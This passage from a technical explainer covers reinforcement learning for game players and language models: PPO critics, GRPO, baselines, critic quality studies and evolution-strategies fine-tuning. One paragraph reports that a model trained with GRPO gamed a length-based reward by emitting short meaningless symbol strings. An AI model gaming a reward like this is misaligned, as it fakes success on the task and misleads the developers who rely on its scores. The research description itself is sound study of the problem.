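This also saves a lot of simulation, because the algorithm can test thousands of candidate policies against the same stored estimates. Cross-entropy has to play new games with every candidate, and good players' games are very long. Gabillon and colleagues used nine better features, six from Dellacherie and three from Thiery and Scherrer. On the full-size board, CBMPI averaged 21 million lines after 256 million simulated placements. Cross-entropy needed 1.7 billion placements, more than six times as many,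 to reach 20 million lines. The best single player from CBMPI averaged 51 million lines, a record at the time.

With the same nine features, λ-policy iteration cleared only 2,500 lines, although its simulation budget was much smaller. Its value estimates worked badly for choosing moves, but value estimates were still useful for training a policy. When Gabillon and colleagues removed the learned value function from CBMPI and used only the lines cleared in the short simulations, the score on the full-size board dropped from 21 million to 12 million.

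The sixfold saving did not appear with the 22 older features on a half-height board, where CBMPI and cross-entropy each used 150 million placements to reach similar scores. The sample of boards also came from games by a strong player that cross-entropy had already trained, and the comparison doesn't count that training. Algorta and Şimşek list this dependence on an existing good player among the game's unsolved problems.

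Performance also improved significantly when the researchers included boards of many different heights in the training data. A strong player keeps its pile low, so its games had given the policy few tall boards to train on.

### Later work with more weights

The Tetris players have 21 or 22 weights and the backgammon networks have thousands, so they differ in size as well as in game. In *High-Dimensional Function Approximation for Knowledge-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Jaśkowski, Szubert and colleagues (2015) varied the number of weights within one game. They used SZ-Tetris, which has only the two most awkward pieces, so games are short and experiments take little computation.

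With the 21 older features, TD learning still cleared almost no lines after a million games, while cross-entropy averaged 117. The researchers then replaced the features with lookup tables. Each table covered a 3 × 3 patch of the board and stored a weight for each of the 512 possible patterns of full and empty squares. With these tables, which held 36,864 weights in total, TD learning averaged 183 lines. With 4 × 4 patches and about 4.5 million weights, it averaged 218, and its best player cleared 295, the highest score reported for the game at the time.

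Cross-entropy, by contrast, never found a player that cleared more than 20 lines when it had 36,864 weights to set. A direct search designed for many parameters averaged 220 lines with the same 3 × 3 tables, compared with 183 for TD learning. However, it played 100 million games to reach that average, while TD learning played 4 million.

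## Language models trained with and without a value estimate

Programs that play backgammon and Tetris are much smaller than large language models, but people who train language models face the same choice. The language model is always the policy, but they disagree about whether a second network should estimate values while the policy learns.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit. In a maths task, a program then compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward R of 1 or 0. All earlier rewards are 0, and developers usually set γ = 1, so the return from every token is R. V(s) is then the probability that the model, writing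 as it currently does, will finish the answer correctly from state s.

Suppose an answer has three steps, each treated as a single action. The model starts with a 0.5 chance of success. It first picks a good method, which raises the chance to 0.8, then makes an algebra mistake, which lowers it to 0.2. The third step gives a wrong final answer, so the reward R is 0. Ideally, training would encourage the first step and discourage the second, even though the only reward is the 0 at the end.

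### PPO and the parameter λ

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is an actor-critic method. It weights each action by its *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The critic is commonly another copy of the language model with an output that gives a number instead of a token. PPO estimates advantages from the critic's TD errors, written δₜ:

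Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

λ sets how much the estimate relies on bootstrapping, as in λ-policy iteration for Tetris. If the critic's values in the example are exactly right, the advantages are as follows.

| Step | V before the step | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good method | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Slip | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
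| Final answer | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V(sₜ), so the good method is penalised for a later failure. This averages out over many answers, because 80% of those that reach the same point succeed. At λ = 0 the good method is credited immediately, but only because the critic's estimate of 0.8 is correct.

When answers are long, advantage estimates rely heavily on the critic even if λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens, the final TD error, the only one that contains the reward, has a weight of about 0.00004 in the first token's advantage. Many recent systems therefore set λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for an answer of L tokens. This makes the weight about e^(−1/α) at any length, so a larger α means less bootstrapping. The weight is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

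PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. With ρ for a token's new probability divided by its old one, it maximises the average of

min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where clip holds ρ within the stated range. If ε = 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising it beyond 0.12 brings no further gain. This lets developers make several updates from the same answers, although the policy has changed slightly since it wrote them.

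### GRPO compares answers to the same question

Training a critic takes a lot of compute and memory. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PPO for reasoning models commonly requires a value network about as large as the policy. The critic is also hard to train because, as Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ*, the reward comes only at the end, while the critic has to be accurate at every token. The policy also starts out competent from its earlier training on text, so the critic has to catch up.

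Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the others, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. GRPO then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

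GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the three-step answer is one of the failures, the tokens in its good method and the tokens in the slip all get −0.58. The group mean estimates the value of the question before the model has written anything, and Parthasarathi and colleagues note that this estimate becomes less and less accurate for later tokens. GRPO therefore does estimate value, but only once per question, from newly sampled answers, and it discards the estimate after the update.

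DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. Open-source developers largely abandoned critics after that, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged

Both methods subtract something from the reward, and at λ = 1 that is all PPO's critic does. Let b(s) be any quantity that depends on the state but not on the action chosen there. Its average contribution to the policy gradient in state s is

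Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s)

Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, and b(s) is the same for every action, this equals

b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The contribution is zero in every state, so it is also zero over whole episodes. The proof holds even when b(s) is far from V(s).

A bad baseline makes the gradient samples noisier. Suppose a model chooses with equal probability between two tokens, one that always leads to a correct answer and one that never does. The gradient of log π with respect to the right token's preference is +0.5 when the model picks that token and −0.5 when it picks the other. With the correct baseline, 0.5, both choices give a sample of 0.25. The samples are 0.5 and 0 with no baseline, and −4.5 and 5 with a baseline of 10, but the mean is still 0.25 in both cases.

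At λ = 0, the critic also replaces the reward. If it wrongly estimates the value as 0.3 after the right token and 0.6 after the wrong one, the average gradient is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075. Training then makes the right token less likely, and more samples don't correct the error. At λ = 0.5, the estimate weights the critic's values and the real outcomes equally, and the gradient is +0.0875, which has the correct sign but is about a third of the correct size. A wrong critic therefore increases variance when developers use it only as a baseline, and also adds bias when they use it for bootstrapping.

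GRPO's group mean doesn't quite satisfy the condition on b(s), because it includes the reward of the answer it is subtracted from. Wei and colleagues show that this shrinks the average gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/G, to three quarters for a group of four, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers fail or nearly all succeed. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division, so the advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25.

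The proof is about averages, but real updates use finite batches. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, add that a wrong baseline can flip the sign of an advantage and so change which tokens PPO clips when it makes several updates from one batch.

### Batch size and task length

The average gradient matters most when each update uses many answers, and the noise matters most when it uses few. Wei and colleagues turned this into a prediction about when a critic helps. They describe each method by two numbers. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, so c = 1 means that the directions match. Its noise scale ν is the variance of a single answer's gradient relative to the squared length of the average update. With B answers per update, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is roughly

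c / √(1 + ν/B)

If PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, then with 100 answers per update the cosine is 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000 answers, the cosines are 0.76 and 0.85. They are equal at about 4,300 answers. A larger batch reduces noise, but PPO's cosine cannot exceed its c of 0.8 at any batch size.

The researchers tested the idea in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, on three kinds of task:

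- In two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a jointed body run), episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions and the reward came only at the end.
- In maths, a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens.
- In terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked at a computer's command line for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests of the result set the reward.

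PPO and GRPO used the same rule for updating the policy and the same number of answers per update. PPO's critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution. The table gives the language models' average test scores in per cent.

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
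| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO scored higher than GRPO with small batches. With large batches, GRPO beat the PPO version that bootstrapped heavily (α = 0.1) and matched the other PPO versions. Results on the control tasks mostly followed the same pattern. On those tasks, the researchers also ran PPO at λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline. It scored within 0.004 of the version that bootstrapped lightly (α = 1.5), on a scale from 0 to 1. In these tasks at least, light bootstrapping added almost nothing to the benefit of the baseline.

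PPO, which uses a critic, did better relative to GRPO on longer tasks. On Pendulum, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO at batch sizes of 4 and up when episodes had 5 actions, 256 and up when they had 25, and only at 65,536 when they had 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the two lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size. This happens because GRPO's gradient for an answer adds up one random term per action, all multiplied by the same final reward. Each extra action adds variance, while the reward stays between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on this variance that grows in proportion to the number of actions. In their measurements, GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 at 5 actions to 4,032 at 200.

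They also checked the formula, using about two million episodes to estimate the true gradient at each of many points in training. On HalfCheetah, the predicted cosines were typically within 0.003 of the measured ones. GRPO always had the better alignment there, but PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't reliably reduce noise, even though that is its purpose.

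Computing time can decide the choice between PPO and GRPO. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 hours of graphics-processor time against 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 for preparing the critic, which all the PPO runs shared, but even with those added, PPO used less than half as much time as GRPO. With 2,048 answers per update, the scores were equal and GRPO used 18–29% less time. A critic is therefore most useful when answers are slow to produce, as with agents that run programs and wait for results. Developers who can generate thousands of short answers quickly have little reason to keep one. The evidence is weaker for terminal tasks than for maths, because Wei and colleagues trained each version only once on the terminal tasks.

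### Critics that barely distinguish one step from the next

These results depend on how good the critics are, and several teams found that ordinary critics are poor. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, built a benchmark for measuring critics. They had a model answer about 1,000 maths problems and took about 5,000 partial answers from its attempts. The model then completed each partial answer 20 times, and they used the share of correct completions as the reference value.

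On problems it had not trained on, PPO's critic had an average error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for GRPO's group mean, which assigns one value to the whole answer. The critic's error was 0.152 on problems it had trained on. Its estimates clustered so closely around the group mean that it was, in effect, using more computation to produce nearly the same value. Part of the measured error comes from the reference values, which are themselves estimated from twenty completions. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the share of twenty completions that succeed is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would have a measured error well above zero.

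Li and colleagues estimated the true chance of success within single answers more precisely, by completing each unfinished answer at least 128 times. This chance often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate hardly changed, a problem they call *value flattening*. During training, the critic became better at telling good answers from bad ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer. The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. As they enlarged the grid, the critic's value estimates became smoother across it and less accurate.

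They trace the flattening partly to the critic's loss. At λ = 1 the target at every token is the final reward R. For T predictions vₜ with mean v̄, the loss for one answer splits exactly into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the answer, which adds to the loss even when the predictions are correct. In the three-step example, the correct values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31, while a critic that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of only 0.25. The loss is still right in principle, because the true values would give the lowest average loss if the model continued many times from each point, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. But a long unfinished answer almost never occurs twice, so the critic is usually trained on only one outcome for each.

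Their other explanation is that training on every token is redundant. Neighbouring states differ by only one token and produce nearly the same gradient, so the critic receives almost the same update thousands of times. Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. The critic's errors about changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. Choosing three points at random, which also confines the variance penalty to three predictions, left the policy slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Good spacing and coverage of the late part of the answer therefore seem to matter more than the small number of points.

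Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, blame the design of the network. They trained critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the values of one fixed policy. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. An ordinary critic computes its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential steps than that. The team instead proposes a *generative critic*, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the unfinished answer before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its error was lower than the ordinary critic's at every size and kept falling as the network grew.

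When the researchers only prompted GPT-5 for estimates, its mean squared error was 0.129, against 0.051 for their much smaller trained critic. Mathematical knowledge was not enough for this task, and GPT-5 had little information about how often this particular policy made mistakes.

Both remedies improved the final policies. The table shows average accuracy on maths tests, in per cent. The two studies used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

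| Study and policy | GRPO | PPO, ordinary critic | PPO, improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Shan and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

The near-ties between GRPO and ordinary PPO at 8 billion parameters agree with what Wei and colleagues found in maths at moderate batch sizes. The gains from better critics suggest that value estimates can contribute more than those ties show. Li and colleagues' remedy is evidence that network design isn't the whole explanation, since it changed only where an ordinary critic received its training signal. The remedy adds no network, whereas each round of training with the generative critic takes about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO. Neither team varied the batch size, so their improved critics may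 lose their lead where GRPO can average over thousands of answers.

Chen and colleagues improved value estimates without training a critic. Their method, Hista, compares the policy's internal activations at one point in an answer with those at points in other answers to the same question, then averages the rewards of the closest matches. Its estimates were about as accurate as those obtained by completing each unfinished answer twice. When they added it to a variant of GRPO and trained four Qwen3 models, the average score rose by 1.3 to 2.3 points for three of them and fell by 0.4 for the fourth.

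### Critic errors outside the training data

A critic for a language model always extrapolates to some extent, because the policy changes with every update and starts to write answers unlike those the critic trained on. GRPO avoids this problem by computing its baseline from the current policy's own answers.

The errors can be large. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so any sound method should have reached a reward of nearly 1. With λ = 0.99, training was unstable, and the critic predicted values below 0 or above 1 even though it was estimating a probability. Passing its output through a function bounded between 0 and 1 removed the extreme values and let the reward approach 1.

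Bootstrapping can also conceal such errors. When Qi and colleagues trained the critic on targets that included its own earlier predictions, it soon matched the targets almost perfectly because it had learned to reproduce those predictions, but the policy's training remained unstable. They therefore trained the critic on the final rewards alone and used bootstrapping only to compute the policy's advantages. Their full method, with one answer per question, matched or beat a group method with 16 answers per question when both used the same total number of answers.

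*S3AC* (2026) makes similar choices. Its critic also learns from final rewards, at five times the policy's learning rate. Before the main training, the critic is trained on answers from policies of different strengths, because long correct answers are otherwise too rare in its data. In current recipes like these, the critic is a network that learns from Monte Carlo returns instead of by TD and extends those estimates to new states.

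Shan and colleagues tested pretrained critics on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The generative critic's squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, 39% lower on easier competition maths, 53% lower on harder problems, and 49% lower on science questions. However, the ordinary critic's error was smaller on the hard problems than on familiar ones, probably because the outcomes of a policy that nearly always fails are easy to predict. A low error on new data is therefore weak evidence that a critic can judge individual steps.

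### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, ask why training without a critic works at all on long answers. They argue that such training uses value information beyond the final reward, and that this information is present in *backpropagation*, the backward calculation that finds how each parameter affects the loss.

The argument begins with an idealised task in which states are lists of numbers, everything changes smoothly and all the randomness comes from outside the policy. One can then calculate how much the return Gₜ would change per small nudge to the state at step t. This slope is calculated backwards, from later steps to earlier ones. At each step, it equals the nudge's effect on the immediate reward plus its effect on the next state multiplied by the slope at that next state. Averaged over the randomness,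 it equals ∂V/∂s, the slope of the value function V. The backward calculation therefore produces samples of ∂V/∂s, although no network has learned V.

In real language models, the chain breaks at every token, because choosing one token from a list is not a smooth operation. But in a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention lets later positions draw directly on the internal activations at earlier ones, so gradients can flow back that way. Asadulaev and colleagues derive a bound on what is lost at the break, and this bound is small when the model is nearly certain of each token.

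They tested a consequence of the theory on 20 versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, saved at different stages of its initial training. For each version, they multiplied the strength of the estimated value signal by the room left for improvement. This score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the reward gained from a short run of GRPO. The sum of the score and the model's starting reward had a correlation of 0.73 with its final reward.

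The experiment supports the prediction about which models are ready for reinforcement learning, but it has little relevance to long answers. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D), and the reward was the probability of the correct letter, which varies smoothly. There was no chain of decisions to sort into good and bad ones. In ordinary GRPO, the backward calculation also starts from a single advantage shared by the whole answer. Attention carries back information about how earlier activations affected the probabilities of later tokens, but it is hard to see how that alone could reveal that an answer used a good method but got the algebra wrong.

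GRPO's success does not require such a signal either. Good steps occur more often in answers that succeed, so averaging over enough answers favours them even when each answer has only one advantage. This requires the large batches that Wei and colleagues observed. A direct test would check whether, in long answers with one known mistake, the backward signal at that step differs from the signal at the sound ones.

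## Evolution strategies: following expected reward by random changes to the weights

GRPO has no critic, but it still uses backpropagation and calculates how to change the probability of each token. Evolution strategies (ES) avoid both by adding random noise to all the weights of a policy, scoring each altered copy, and moving the weights towards the noise that came with high scores. Hill-climbing in backgammon and the cross-entropy method in Tetris also changed weights at random, but they used the scores only to decide which players to keep, whereas ES uses them to estimate a gradient.

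### Estimating a slope from scores alone

Let F(θ) be the score of a policy with weights θ, such as its return over one episode. ES does not climb F itself. It climbs the average score of policies scattered around θ:

F_σ(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ]

Here ε holds one independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each weight, and σ is the noise scale. The log-derivative trick behind the policy gradient also gives the slope of this average. The random object is now a set of weights, θ′ = θ + σε, instead of an episode. The logarithm of its probability density is −|θ′ − θ|² / 2σ² plus a constant, and the gradient of that with respect to θ is (θ′ − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. Therefore

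∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ]

The gradient is the average of score times perturbation, divided by the noise scale σ. A program estimates it by drawing n perturbations εᵢ and running one copy of the policy with each to get a score Fᵢ. It then changes θ by α × (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ.

Take F(θ) = −θ² at θ = 1, where the true gradient is −2. With σ = 0.1 and the two perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1, the copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and score −1.21 and −0.81. The estimate is

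½ × [ (−1.21)(+1) + (−0.81)(−1) ] / 0.1 = ½ × (−0.4) / 0.1 = −2

Separately, the two copies would have given −12.1 and +8.1. Pairing each perturbation with its mirror image cancels whatever the two scores have in common, much as a baseline does for REINFORCE.

ES does not need F itself to have a slope. Suppose that in the two-step task the policy always takes the action it prefers. Let x be its preference for Right over Left, and y its preference for A over B. The score jumps between 0, 1 and 3, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the average score of policies randomly perturbed around x = y = 0 is 1.25, and this average has a slope of about 0.2/σ in x and 0.6/σ in y. ES therefore raises both preferences, which leads the policy to choose Right and then A.

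Training raises the average reward over the whole cloud, but people will use the policy at its centre. This difference is harmless when the reward is −θ², because the average is −θ² − σ², which has the same slope. But a sharp peak can make it matter. Suppose a policy with one weight scores 10 when the weight is within 0.01 of some value, 0 just outside that range, and 6 across a broad plateau elsewhere. With σ = 0.1, a cloud centred on the peak averages only 0.8, because 92% of its copies miss the peak. A cloud well inside the plateau averages about 6, so ES favours the plateau.

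### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compared this estimator with the policy gradient. Both methods add noise to find what raises the reward. A policy gradient adds it to every action, which is why GRPO's estimates became noisier on longer tasks. If each action is a coin flip controlled by the same preference, the random factor that multiplies the return has a variance of 0.25 for one action, 25 for 100 and 250 for 1,000. ES draws its noise once per episode, so the corresponding factor, ε/σ, has the same variance however long the episode lasts.

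ES therefore doesn't need discounting or a critic, which both reduce variance at the risk of bias. It uses only the total score, so it doesn't matter when a reward arrived or which action earned it. Salimans and colleagues tested the claim about length on the Atari game Pong, with the policy choosing a new action every one, two, three or four frames. Each version learned the game in around 100 updates, although the number of decisions per game varied fourfold.

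The number of weights causes more trouble. Each copy differs from θ in every weight, and its one score reflects all the changes together. If F is linear near θ, N mirrored pairs give an estimate whose average squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient, where d is the number of weights. This follows from a formula that *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) derives for a single weight matrix. With 100 pairs, the factor is 0.11 for 10 weights and about 10,000 for a million.

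However, much of this error may be harmless. If the score depends on only k directions in weight space, the error within those directions has a factor of (k + 1)/N, and the rest of the error moves the weights without changing the score. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model whose input features are duplicated. This doubles the number of weights, but ES learns exactly as before if the noise and learning rate are suitably rescaled.

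### Atari games and simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained ES policies on 51 Atari games and compared them with published results for A3C, an actor-critic method. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Scores on individual games differed widely, with ES scoring 11,200 points to A3C's 106 in Kangaroo, but 9.5 to A3C's 552 in Breakout. ES used about three times as many frames as A3C but roughly the same amount of neural-network computation, because it needed no backward pass or value network.

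It also ran very fast when spread across many machines. Each machine knew the others' random seeds and could rebuild their noise, so it had to send them only its score. With 720 processors, training on each game took about an hour. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

On six simpler robot tasks, ES matched the final performance of TRPO, a policy-gradient method. It needed 0.3 to 1.2 times as much experience as TRPO on four of the tasks, and seven to eight times as much on the other two, which involved hopping and walking. Some humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the team never saw with TRPO.

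The noise has to change behaviour in useful ways, and at first it often did not. In some Atari games, random weights tended to produce policies that took the same action whatever was on the screen, so comparing their scores was of little use. Adding a normalisation step largely solved the problem by making the network more sensitive to small changes in the image.

### Fine-tuning whole language models

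In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to every weight of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per update. Earlier work had used populations in the thousands for far smaller networks. Few researchers had expected ES to work on models with billions of weights, and in SZ-Tetris the cross-entropy method had failed with only 36,864 weights.

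Their version is simple. It draws 30 sets of noise with σ = 0.001, adds each set to a copy of the model's weights, and has each copy answer the training questions. It then rescales the 30 scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averages the noise sets, weighted by these scores. Each copy writes its most probable next token, so all the randomness is in the weights. The program stores random seeds instead of the noise itself and perturbs the model one layer at a time, which keeps memory use close to that of running the model.

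The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the best of four GRPO versions for each model.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | Best GRPO version | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
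| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest every time with the same settings throughout, while the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. But the margin depends heavily on the quality of the baseline. A different implementation of GRPO reached 13.0% on the smallest model, where the original implementation had scored 0.5% at best and made it look as if only ES could improve such a model.

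In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether its answers were right. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes earned this reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a penalty kept it close to the original model. When trained with ES, it never did this, even without a penalty. The final reward also varied less across four runs with ES, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008, compared with at least 0.038 for GRPO.

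The researchers attribute this to ES optimising the average score of many policies with slightly different weights. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights has a low average, like the sharp peak above. They cite an earlier experiment by Joel Lehman and colleagues, in which ES produced networks that withstood changes to their weights better than networks trained on the score of a single policy. This explanation is plausible but unproven. ES also gives no protection against an exploit that all the neighbouring policies share, because their average score is high too.

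### Results with other baselines

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of maths problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were a few points, but on Countdown with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%. Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for ES and 14.9% for GRPO with that model, so the two teams got similar results for ES but very different ones for GRPO.

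Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, criticise Qiu and colleagues for training on the same small set of 200 examples in every update. They used the usual split and small shuffled batches instead. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, plain ES averaged 75.97% across their models, compared with 77.72% for PPO and 78.34% for GRPO.

The paper's own variant of ES reached 78.27%. It takes a step that lowers the reward, estimates the gradient at that worse point, and applies the result to the original weights. This favours weights whose score stays high when they change slightly. The variant used about a tenth of GRPO's memory and an eighteenth of PPO's. On five harder maths tests and one coding test, none of which it had trained on, it had the best average on five of the six.

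ES did better in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, maths, chemistry and reading comprehension, one task at a time. After 300 updates, ES scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on all four tasks. Together, these studies suggest that the two methods perform about equally well on short reasoning tasks, and that which does better depends on the implementation, the settings and the length of training.

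### Why 30 copies can be enough

According to the error formula, 30 copies of a 4-billion-parameter model should give a very poor estimate of the gradient. Hoy and colleagues calculate that, if the score is linear, at most about 8 billionths of the squared movement in each update is along the true gradient.

The method can still work because fine-tuning seems to depend on only a few directions. *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), Cognizant AI Lab's overview of follow-up research, contrasts two cases. If a single rare direction improves the score, a small population becomes very unlikely to find it as the number of weights grows. If the score curves along a small group of directions and is nearly flat along the rest, many random perturbations contain a useful part. The lab, which also produced the original work on language models, reports evidence for the second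 case from toy systems and large models.

Training from random weights appears harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used ES to train a small language model from scratch. They tried populations of up to 1,048,576 and concluded that large populations were necessary. The model used only 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary backpropagation awkward. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of test text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by plain stochastic gradient descent, which usually works poorly for transformers.

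Such populations would be unaffordable if each copy had a full set of noise. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 16.8 million random numbers per copy, and moving them through memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, draws two lists of 4,096 numbers, a and b, and perturbs the weight in row i and column j by σaᵢbⱼ. For an input x, the layer then computes

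(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x)

All the copies share the large product Wx, and each adds a correction that takes little compute. With billions of parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. Each perturbation has a simple structure, but the update is a sum of many perturbations and isn't limited to that structure. On Countdown, EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO on a single graphics processor, which could generate 1,024 answers in parallel with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO.

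The entries aᵢbⱼ have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated, so the average estimate is still right for a linear score. Kaya and Hashemi proved that it is also right for any quadratic score, including −θ². For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplified noise raises the variance by only 0.098%. However, they also constructed a more sharply curved function where the average update pushes the weights away from a maximum. They found little sign of this in a real language model, where changing the noise scale σ mattered far more. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70–100% in two small models.

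They also saved computation by running one copy of the model per perturbation, where EGGROLL runs a mirrored pair. Their version, LOO-ROLL, subtracts the average score of the other copies from each copy's score, much as GRPO subtracts a group mean. With a 14-billion-parameter model, LOO-ROLL reached 52.8% accuracy on competition maths in 29 hours, compared with 44.7% for EGGROLL in the same time. When both versions scored the same number of copies, they differed by only 0.6 points, so the gain came mostly from fitting in 523 updates instead of 200.

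### Drift and forgetting

The noise along flat directions does not disappear. Hoy and colleagues treat it as a random walk. Where the score is flat, the rescaled scores have nothing to do with the noise, so each update moves every weight by a random amount with a variance of α²/N. Over T updates and d weights, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

α² T d / N

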